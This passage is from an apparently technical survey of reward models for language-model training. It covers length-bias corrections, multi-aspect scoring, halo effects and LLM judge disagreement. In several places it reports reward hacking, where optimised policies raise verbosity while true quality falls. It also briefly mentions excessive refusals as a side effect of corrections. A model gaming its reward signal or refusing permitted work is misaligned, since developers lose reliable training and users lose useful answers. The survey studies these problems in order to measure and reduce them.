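The theorem establishes that identical scores can occur with different outcomes, but not how often this happens, so it also doesn't imply that benchmark scores are useless. Wen and others trained ten reward models of varying quality, and accuracy on RewardBench predicted fairly well which ones would produce good results. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

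### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested calibration and the removal of a length direction on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, before and after correction.

When all answers were pooled, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose essay prompts get long answers with high scores, and factual questions get short answers with low scores. Length and reward then rise together across the whole collection, even if the reward model has no preference for length on any single prompt. Subtracting the overall trend would make the model prefer shorter answers.

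The table gives the average correlation among answers to the same prompt. The win rates compare the answers chosen after correction with those chosen before it, controlling for length, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
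| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration left four of the five reward models with a preference for shorter answers to the same prompt. It changed the win rate only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. On school maths problems, the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected were correct 67.9% of the time after calibration, down from 71.5%. Removing the length direction did better in four cases, but it also produced the worst win rate in the table.

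The comparison isn't entirely neutral. The re-test shares three authors with the paper that proposed removing the direction, and it used only one calibration setting, though this was Huang and colleagues' default. The direction also came from long and short answers to the same question, which suits a test that compares answers to the same prompt. Calibration might do better with a separate curve fitted for each type of prompt.

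### What it takes to check a correction

A companion theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* states that a developer can identify which of the four outcomes occurred by training one policy with the correction and one without, then measuring the change in true quality and in every other spurious feature in the two policies' own answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those changes distinguish the outcomes. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different starting models. They want developers to report length, confidence and sycophancy, as well as correctness.

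None of the 30 published works surveyed on reducing bias provides this evidence. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. Twelve report better answers from the corrected policy but do not measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on answer quality. Missing evidence doesn't mean that a method failed, and some of the twelve may well have removed the bias cleanly. But none of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to affect.

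The theorem assumes that the developer can measure true quality, but developers use preference data because they lack such a measure. Any substitute may miss the harm, as MMLU did in the length-penalty experiment. Averages can also hide changes, for instance if a policy becomes overconfident about medicine and too hesitant about history.

A developer who trains on a single score therefore still needs several separate measurements to find out whether correcting it worked. For the warfarin question, a length penalty would favour the short, correct answer, but it might also teach the policy to leave out the advice to ask a pharmacist. The overall score could rise whether or not that advice was lost. Separate checks for correctness and warnings would reveal the loss, but only if somebody had thought to include warnings. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their test can show that a bias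 has not moved to any of the features measured, but not that it hasn't moved elsewhere. They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, a set that does not include the excessive refusals that Miao and others found.

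## How are models trained to score several aspects, and do they beat a single score?

A developer can train a reward model to score each answer on several aspects, such as correctness and brevity. The model usually learns from answers that people or language models have rated one aspect at a time.

### Ratings by people and by GPT-4

The best-known human ratings come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes.

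| Attribute | A mark of 4 | A mark of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Fully in the spirit of the request | Misses what the user wanted |
| Correctness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Entirely wrong or irrelevant |
| Coherence | Clear and consistent throughout | Incomprehensible |
| Complexity | An expert's language | Language that a child can follow |
| Verbosity | Very long for what the prompt asked | As short as possible |

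The instructions to raters call helpfulness the "overall quality rating", so one of the five attributes is an overall score. Complexity and verbosity describe an answer but don't measure how good it is. In one example from the instructions, the prompt is a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 and 2.

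Correctness includes completeness. An accurate answer that is missing a little information gets a 3, and one that mixes correct and incorrect information gets a 2, so the short warfarin answer would probably get a 3 and the long one a 2. The people who wrote these instructions decided how to weigh missing information against a false statement, whereas with preference pairs each rater decides.

At least three people rated each answer. Their agreement on helpfulness was 0.47 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.79 after the researchers clarified the instructions, dropped unreliable raters, kept the three closest ratings of each answer and removed answers on which raters still differed widely. This filtering removed about half the ratings. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43.

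*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the rater, which allowed a much larger dataset of 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each prompt. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty (whether the answer expresses doubt where it should) and helpfulness. It was given a written description of each rating and had to explain the ratings it gave. In a separate step, GPT-4 read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

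Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of GPT-4's four aspect ratings and another on its overall scores, adding the same human preference data to both. The aspect model matched 71.0% of human choices across four datasets, and the overall-score model matched 69.9%. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, the only dataset of the four that neither model had trained on, where the aspect model matched 65.2% and the overall-score model 62.0%. Rating aspects separately may have made GPT-4's judgements more precise. But GPT-4 also saw all four answers side by side when it rated aspects and only one answer when it gave an overall score, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the result.

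### Learning a list of scores

A reward model for aspects has one output for each aspect. If the ratings of an answer are $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and the model predicts $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_k$, the usual loss is the sum of the squared errors:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (\hat a_j - a_j)^2.$$

Suppose a rater gives the short warfarin answer 4 for correctness and 2 for completeness, and the model predicts 3 for both. The loss is $(3-4)^2 + (3-2)^2 = 2$, so training raises the correctness prediction and lowers the completeness prediction. If the model were trained only on the average of the two ratings, a prediction of 3 would have zero loss, and the model would learn nothing from this answer.

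This regression loss needs one answer at a time, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss needs two. Regression also gives the scores a fixed meaning, which Bradley-Terry scores lack. If raters use the scale consistently, a poem and a tax answer that both score 3 are about equally good, so a developer can throw out every answer below 3.

Ratings also show how much better one answer is than another. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, note that once a developer turns ratings into preference pairs, a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. But a comparison can reveal which of two answers is better even when they have the same rating.

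*HelpSteer2* argues that ratings also help with length bias, because a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on the five ratings, and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF's preference pairs. This gap does not show that aspects made the difference, because the same model scored 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer dataset, which has the same five attributes but only one rater per answer. The researchers also chose the weights for combining the five scores by searching for those that did best on RewardBench itself, which inflates the 88.8%. The weight for verbosity was −0.4.

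### ArmoRM and its gate

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model that many later aspect models draw on or are compared with. ArmoRM produces a score in three steps.

1. **Predict the ratings.** ArmoRM starts from a Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and freezes everything except the last layer. A new last layer learns to predict 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets.
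2. **Remove verbosity.** Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM replaces each score $\hat a_j$ with $\hat a_j - \lambda_j \hat a_{\text{verbosity}}$. If helpfulness rises by 0.3 for each extra point of verbosity, a $\lambda$ of about 0.3 removes the connection. The researchers chose each $\lambda_j$ to make the rank correlation with verbosity zero across UltraFeedback's answers.
3. **Weigh the aspects.** A small network called the gate reads the prompt and gives every aspect a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the corrected aspect scores.

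The gate might put most of the weight on safety when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer, and almost none when the prompt is a request for help with algebra.

ArmoRM still produces an overall score, though a developer can see which aspects contributed to it. The aspect weights also come from overall preferences, because the gate learns them from ten datasets of preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The gate therefore estimates the weights that raters implicitly used, and no one is asked to choose better ones.

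The verbosity correction has the same weaknesses as calibration, because it also removes a trend across a whole collection of answers.

On a version of RewardBench with an extra category, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from. It gained most on difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8) and on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3). ArmoRM was trained on many more labels, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of aspect scores from that of extra data. But most of the network was frozen, so the Bradley-Terry model's activations already contained information about quality that its single score did not use.

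### Finding aspects without aspect labels

If the activations contain this information, a developer may be able to find aspects without paying anyone to rate them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, propose a method called Decomposed Reward Models. For each preference pair, they take the activations $\phi$ for both answers and subtract one from the other:

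$$z = \phi(\text{prompt}, \text{chosen answer}) - \phi(\text{prompt}, \text{rejected answer}).$$

They computed these differences for 550,000 pairs. Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w$ works as a separate reward model with the score $w \cdot \phi$. A Gemma model with 2 billion parameters yields 2,048 directions.

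Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions on questions where a particular quality decides which answer is better. The table compares the best direction for each quality with an ordinary single score trained on the same activations and pairs.

| Quality tested | Single score | Best of 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% |
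| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% |

The researchers picked the best direction for each quality using the test questions themselves, and some qualities had little more than 80 questions. With that few questions, the best of 100 directions would get about 64% right even if all of them performed at chance. The results for humour and user-friendliness are too high to be due to chance alone, but they would probably be lower on new questions. The directions are also unlabelled, and the same one did best on both humour and user-friendliness, so it can't represent just one of them.

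The method makes little use of the raters' choices. Reversing every label would turn each $z$ into $-z$ and leave the principal components unchanged. The components therefore describe how answers differ, much like the features Movva and colleagues extracted before looking at any votes, and someone still has to decide which end of each direction is better.

Luo and colleagues derive an approximate link between principal components and Bradley-Terry training, but the sign is wrong. For a small score gap $t$,

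$$\log \text{sigmoid}(t) \approx -0.69 + \frac{t}{2} - \frac{t^2}{8}.$$

The method first shifts the differences so that they average zero, which makes the middle term average zero too. Only a penalty on variation remains, so Bradley-Terry training would favour the directions with the least variation rather than the most. Therefore, only the method's results support it.

In those results, the first direction was about as accurate as the ordinary score on RewardBench overall (73.5% against 73.3% for the Gemma model), possibly because the activations came from a model already trained on preferences. To adapt to a new user, the method uses a few of that user's choices to weight each direction in proportion to $e^{-\text{loss}}$, so the directions that best predict those choices get the most weight. Luo and colleagues report that this worked better than a single score.

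### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Most comparisons between aspect models and ordinary reward models use different data for each. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, avoided this problem by collecting attribute ratings and preferences for the same answers. After rating two answers on the five attributes, the HelpSteer2 raters said which was better, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label.

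| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons with strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

The best version with ratings beat the best version with comparisons by 0.3 points on RewardBench. This is effectively a tie, because the benchmark has 2,985 test pairs and chance produces an error of about half a point. Combining ratings and comparisons added 0.7 points to the better version's score. Extrapolation, which pushes the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training moved them, added another 0.4 points.

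Combining ratings and comparisons probably helped because comparisons can distinguish between answers with equal ratings. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating. The strength of a preference also matters, since the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores it, did worse than one that uses it.

The winning ratings were of helpfulness, the overall attribute, so these results don't set one score against several, though they are often read that way. Adding the other four attributes lowered the total by 0.6 points. They helped only on difficult chat questions (85.5 against 84.2), and a loss on easier chat questions outweighed this gain. *HelpSteer2-Preference* says aspect ratings make a reward model somewhat interpretable, though less so than a model that writes out its reasons.

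The raters had also explained their choices in writing, but training on these explanations didn't help. A model that learned to write an explanation before naming the better answer scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one that learned only to name the better answer. The researchers caution that the explanations were free-form and the dataset was small.

### Asking the policy for particular ratings

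Accuracy on a fixed test is only part of what a reward model is for. *HelpSteer2* also compares policies that used the ratings in different ways. DPO used only helpfulness, treating the answer with the higher rating as the preferred one. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, maximised a weighted sum of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. A method called SteerLM 2.0 kept all five scores separate and trained the policy to write answers that would get a requested list of ratings $a$. Its ideal policy is

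$$\pi(y \mid x, a) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x),$$

where $P(a \mid x,y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that answer $y$ would get those ratings. An answer becomes more likely the better it fits the request. The researchers asked for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 on complexity and verbosity. A weighted sum can't express this, because it always rewards either more verbosity or less.

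| Method | Scores used | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | None | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | Helpfulness | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| PPO | Weighted sum of three | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | Five requested ratings | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

Higher is better on all four tests. SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-Bench, which has many requests with several requirements, and worst on AlpacaEval and Arena Hard. DPO with helpfulness alone did best on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard. The methods also used different algorithms and prompts, so the table is weak evidence of how much the choice of scores mattered. It does show that keeping five scores did not produce a policy that was better on all four tests.

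### Training both kinds of score together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combine the two approaches in one network. The network reads an answer once, and two output heads use the same activations. One head gives an overall score $s$ and learns from preference pairs, while the other gives aspect scores and learns from ratings. The loss adds the two familiar losses together:

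$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\big(s(\text{preferred}) - s(\text{other})\big) + \sum_{j}(\hat a_j - a_j)^2.$$

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. ODIN also has two heads, but its second head measures only length.

The table shows RewardBench scores for models trained on one kind of label and for the two heads of the joint model. "Pairs" are preference pairs from a large collection called Unified-Feedback.

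| Base model and data | Pairs only | Ratings only | Joint model, overall head | Joint model, average of aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

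Training the two heads together improved both in all four settings. As Zhang and colleagues expected, models trained on ratings alone did badly when they had few ratings. Adding pairs raised the accuracy of Mistral's aspect scores by 13.9 points when it was trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 20,000 rated answers. But Gemma had 240,000 ratings from UltraFeedback and still performed no better than chance without pairs, so a shortage of ratings isn't the only problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback are less reliable than human ratings like HelpSteer2's, though Mistral did better with UltraFeedback.

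The joint model had more data than either of the models it was compared with, which could account for some of the gain. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gives a fairer comparison, because the pairs and the ratings both came from UltraFeedback. The overall score rose from 52.9 to 56.4 when the model also learned the ratings. Both figures are close to chance, so the result is only weak evidence for joint training.

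The paper claims that its 7-billion-parameter model outperforms the 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, but their scores of 89.0 and 88.8 are a tie. Matching a model ten times as large is still impressive. The smaller model also learned from 40,000 preference pairs that the larger one never saw, and it used a gate like ArmoRM's to combine its aspect scores. With a plain average, it scored only 79.9. A plain average counts verbosity and complexity as merits, which may explain much of this gap.

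### Optimising on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether aspect ratings make reward hacking harder. They trained reward models on the Skywork80K preference pairs, then optimised a small Gemma policy against them on prompts from Unified-Feedback. A separate reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, served as the gold standard. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n with up to 405 answers. The reinforcement learning had no drift penalty, and omitting it makes hacking easier.

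The gold score of ODIN's policy fell during reinforcement learning. GRM, which adds a text-writing task to reward model training, got worse under best-of-n. Averaging the scores of separately trained overall and aspect models worked better than either method, and the gold score rose steadily. But under best-of-n, the average did worse than the ordinary overall model alone because the aspect model was weak. The joint model's gold score rose in both tests and was the highest. Its overall head did about as well alone as when averaged with the aspect scores, so the aspect ratings seem to help mainly by shaping the model's activations during training.

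Zhang and colleagues found that optimising against the ordinary reward model raised only the answers' complexity and verbosity, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Optimising against the joint model raised all five. However, these scores came from the joint model's own aspect head, so they are not an independent check.

The gold standard was itself a reward model, and no people judged the answers. GPT-4o compared some of the trained policies, and preferred the one trained with the joint model to the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 71% to 76% of cases. It was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. With the larger Mistral base model, the ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though the joint model still did better.

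Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall head benefits. Once training has converged, every answer satisfies

$$\text{average aspect score} \geq c \times \text{overall score} - \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an overall score of 6 guarantees an average of at least 2, and an overall score of 4 guarantees at least 1. The theorem assumes that the aspect ratings, added together, tend to rise with the overall preference. If the two are unrelated, $c$ is zero and the guarantee is empty.

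The assumption is reasonable for most data, since people usually prefer correct and helpful answers. But a higher overall score only raises the guaranteed minimum for an answer's aspect scores, so its actual aspect scores can still be lower than those of an answer with a lower overall score. The average can also hide a serious fault, as it did for the long warfarin answer.

### Do aspect models judge content better?

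RM-Bench can show whether style affects aspect models less than ordinary reward models. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its easy pairs, and the worse answer does in its hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues compared nine published reward models on it. HelpSteer2's largest reward model, an aspect model with 340 billion parameters, had the best accuracy on hard pairs (56.1%) and the worst on easy pairs (81.0%). An ordinary Skywork model with 8 billion parameters got 46.6% on hard pairs and 89.0% on easy pairs. Elaborate style affected the aspect model less, as one would hope from a model with a separate score for verbosity.

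On pairs with the same style, however, it got 71.4%, and the much smaller Skywork model got 74.7%. Scoring verbosity separately seems to have reduced a bias without improving the judgement of content. Shinoda and colleagues found the same when they corrected ordinary reward models. Zhang and colleagues add that their aspect model often gave different complexity scores to two answers in the same style, and these errors can outweigh a real difference in correctness.

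### Does knowing more aspects lead to better policies?

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) measure how much information about each aspect ordinary reward models already contain. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness and HelpSteer's five attributes. They freeze a reward model and train a simple classifier on its activations to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct. If the classifier succeeds, the activations must contain information about correctness, whether or not the reward model's score uses it.

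No reward model came near the top on all six aspects, but some of the individual results are hard to interpret. Five of the 16 models in the main results scored exactly 90.9% on the easier complexity test, the score expected from a classifier that always gives the more common answer.

To see whether this knowledge matters for training, the researchers built ten reward models and used each to train the same policy. For every aspect, a reward model's accuracy on MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat the untrained one. But the reward models differed only in their base model (3 or 8 billion parameters) and the number of preference pairs they had seen (50,000 to 400,000). A larger model with more data should be better at everything, so almost any sensible test might have predicted the results equally well. All ten also learned from overall preferences, so the experiment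 does not show that training on aspect ratings would help.

A second experiment used aspects to decide when to trust the overall score. During reinforcement learning, the researchers ignored any answer whose activations were far from the typical activations for each of the six aspects, on the theory that its reward score was based on unknown criteria. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the untrained policy, compared with about 57% under ordinary training and 54% when they ignored the same number of answers at random. Each win rate comes from a single training run.

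### Replacing the overall score or adding to it

The evidence favours adding aspect scores to the overall score. On the same data, scoring five attributes worked slightly worse than scoring helpfulness alone, and models trained only on ratings could fail badly when there were few ratings or the base model was small. Joint training improved the overall score in the four main comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, but made it slightly less accurate when they gave the ratings ten times their usual weight. Even ArmoRM uses overall preferences to train both the network it starts from and the weights in its gate.

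The size of the benefit is uncertain, because most of these results come from RewardBench or from other models' judgements. Preference pairs are cheaper to collect than careful ratings, so a developer will usually have many more of them. The developer could then use a few thousand well-checked ratings to train a second head, which would add little computation when the model runs.

Aspect scores may be useful even if they don't improve accuracy. A correctness score of 2 for the long warfarin answer shows a developer what to fix, while an overall score of 3 does not. But this works only if the correctness score measures correctness, and in HelpSteer2 the correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 with the helpfulness ratings.

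## Are aspect scores really separate measurements?

The halo effect is one possible reason HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness ratings match so closely. Psychologists have studied this effect, in which a rater's general impression influences each particular rating, since Edward Thorndike described it in 1920. A rater who admires the long warfarin answer for its thoroughness may also rate it highly for correctness, despite its dangerous error.

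A high correlation between aspect scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because good qualities often go together. Someone who understands drug interactions will probably write an answer that is both correct and complete. The halo effect is the part of the correlation that comes from the rater rather than the answers.

### What five correlated scores are worth

Suppose an answer gets $k$ aspect scores with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of aspects has the same correlation $\rho$. The average of the scores then has variance $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\rho)/k$, while the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of scores:

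$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

The table applies this to five aspects. The last column gives the typical gap between two of an answer's scores, $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between aspects | Effective number of scores | Typical gap between two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.41 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.18 |
| 0.94 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.20 |

When aspect scores have a correlation of 0.98, a developer who pays for five ratings gets little more information than one would give. Answers would almost never score 4 on one aspect and 2 on another, as the two warfarin answers do. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the typical gap between two aspects is 0.2, a tenth of the gap in those answers.

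The formula is calculated over a whole collection of answers, so it can undervalue a score that rarely differs from the others. If correctness differs from the general impression in only one answer out of a hundred, the correlation will still be high, even though that answer may be dangerous.

### People rating criteria together or one at a time

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, had crowd workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task covered either one criterion or all five. A worker's marks for the same text varied less between criteria when all five were rated together, with a variance of 0.338 instead of 0.538 for reviews and 0.404 instead of 0.558 for profiles.

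Part of the drop occurred because workers avoided extreme marks more when they rated everything at once. This also made their marks vary less from text to text, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles. But the variance between criteria fell more, by 37% and 28%, which suggests a halo effect as well.

The comparison wasn't fully controlled. Many workers took part in both conditions, and the joint task came last. The separate tasks also ran on different days, so day-to-day changes in a worker's standards could have widened the differences between those marks.

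### Several scores in one reply

When a language model writes several scores in one reply, each score can also depend on the ones before it. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. The summaries came from SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries with expert ratings. Coherence means that the sentences build on one another, and consistency means that the facts match the article.

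GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores for the same summaries had a correlation of 0.979, while the human experts' scores had a correlation of 0.315. These figures cover only this pair of aspects. By the formula above, GPT-4's two scores were equivalent to 1.01 independent scores and the experts' to 1.52. However, the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, which left little variation that could correlate with their coherence scores.

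The correlation doesn't show whether the first score influenced the second or a general impression influenced both. To test whether earlier scores influence later ones, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score coherence first, second, third or fourth. The rank correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively. Scoring other aspects first therefore seems to reduce agreement with the experts slightly.

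Some aspects may be easier to separate than others. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o. This method finds a few hidden variables that could explain many correlated scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on one factor, with loadings of about 0.8, while conciseness and safety were almost unrelated to it. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, so it was still partly distinct. Without human ratings of the same answers, it is unclear how much of the overlap comes from a halo effect.

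### Newer judges with one criterion per prompt

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) returns to SummEval with two newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, using a separate prompt for each criterion and describing what each of the five marks meant. To see whether the judges distinguished the criteria, the researchers measured agreement between each pair of criteria with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average was 0.05 for the experts, 0.06 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.10 for Gemma 3. It was 0.45 for crowd workers, who came much closer to giving a single overall judgment on all four criteria.

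This is not necessarily an improvement on GPT-4's correlation of 0.979, because alpha also counts a difference in level as disagreement. Two criteria that rise and fall together can have a low alpha if one usually gets higher marks. Gemma 3 gave high marks for consistency and much lower ones for fluency, which may explain its alpha of −0.42 for that pair. The two studies also used different models and prompts, so comparing them can't show how much the separate prompts helped.

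Aspect scores can also be wrong even when they are separate measurements. The experts' median mark for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 matched the experts' mark on only 13% of summaries and Qwen 3.5 on 25%. This may be partly because the prompt penalised capitalisation errors and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case.

Haldar and colleagues found that the judges' activations held better information about fluency. When they trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' fluency ratings from a few dozen features of the activations, agreement with the experts on held-out summaries rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen 3.5. Much of this gain came from learning how the experts used the scale, since classifiers given only the judges' output probabilities reached 0.38 and 0.39.

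### Do LLM judges have a stronger halo effect than people?

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined, among other questions, whether the aspect scores given by 12 LLM judges are separate measurements. The judges scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data.

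Good writers tend to do well on several competencies, so raw correlations would exaggerate the halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each mark from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then subtracted these predictions from the marks. The measure of halo is the correlation between competencies in the remainders. It averaged 0.264 for the LLM judges and 0.148 for trained human raters, a difference only just above the planned threshold of 0.10.

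But the human raters had marked different essays from the LLM judges, in English and on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had LLM judges score two sets of English essays on the same traits that the human raters had scored. For each set, Sunkavalli fitted one model to both the human and LLM marks, which reversed the earlier result.

| English essays | Median LLM judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
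| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' values had been between 0 and 0.26 in the first analysis, which fitted the model to human marks alone. Their apparent halo grew because the model changed, so halo figures from studies with different models or essays are not comparable. The second comparison has a weakness too, because Sunkavalli added it in response to an outside review after seeing the first result. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

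### When a model cannot judge the aspect

Aspect scores can also overlap because a model can't measure one of the aspects. An early example comes from *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the test of content and style that researchers used to check corrections for length. It pairs right and wrong answers by the same language model, so that writing quality doesn't give the error away. In one pair, the only difference is that the wrong answer says Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition.

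The researchers plotted the correctness and verbosity scores that Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the largest of the HelpSteer2 reward models, gave to short and long versions of the answers. Ideally, right answers would get higher correctness scores than wrong ones at either length. This separation was clear only for safety prompts, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other fulfils it. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

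The model's overall accuracy shows the same pattern. It preferred the right answer in 87.5% of safety comparisons but only about 60% of mathematics and code comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Adding a separate output for correctness doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Language models have become much better at mathematics and code since 2024, so these figures are out of date, but newer judges still disagree about correctness more than about most other qualities.

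### Agreeing on the aspects and choosing different winners

The evidence for this comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which had 21 LLM judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. It used a separate call for each attribute and repeated each call with the answers in the opposite order.

The researchers left out two judges whose attribute verdicts depended heavily on the order in which the answers were shown. The remaining judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same overall winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different ones. For example, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which of two answers about home workouts was better overall. Yet all 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

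The high average hides greater disagreement on the aspects that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5% of cases, but on factual accuracy in only 64.2% and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%. Two judges of the warfarin answers might therefore agree about completeness and brevity but not about which answer is more accurate.

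Disagreement about attributes doesn't fully explain why judges choose different winners, though. Cao and colleagues selected cases in which both judges had given clear verdicts on at least 20 attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Even a long list of aspects can therefore leave out what decides the choice.

The attribute verdicts may leave out how much weight each judge gives each attribute. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's choices. Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed from other judges' weights, with an average correlation of 0.61. Some attributes may also matter only in combination, which a weighted sum would miss. The judges could also have differed on an attribute for which one of them gave no clear verdict, or on a quality outside the 87 attributes.

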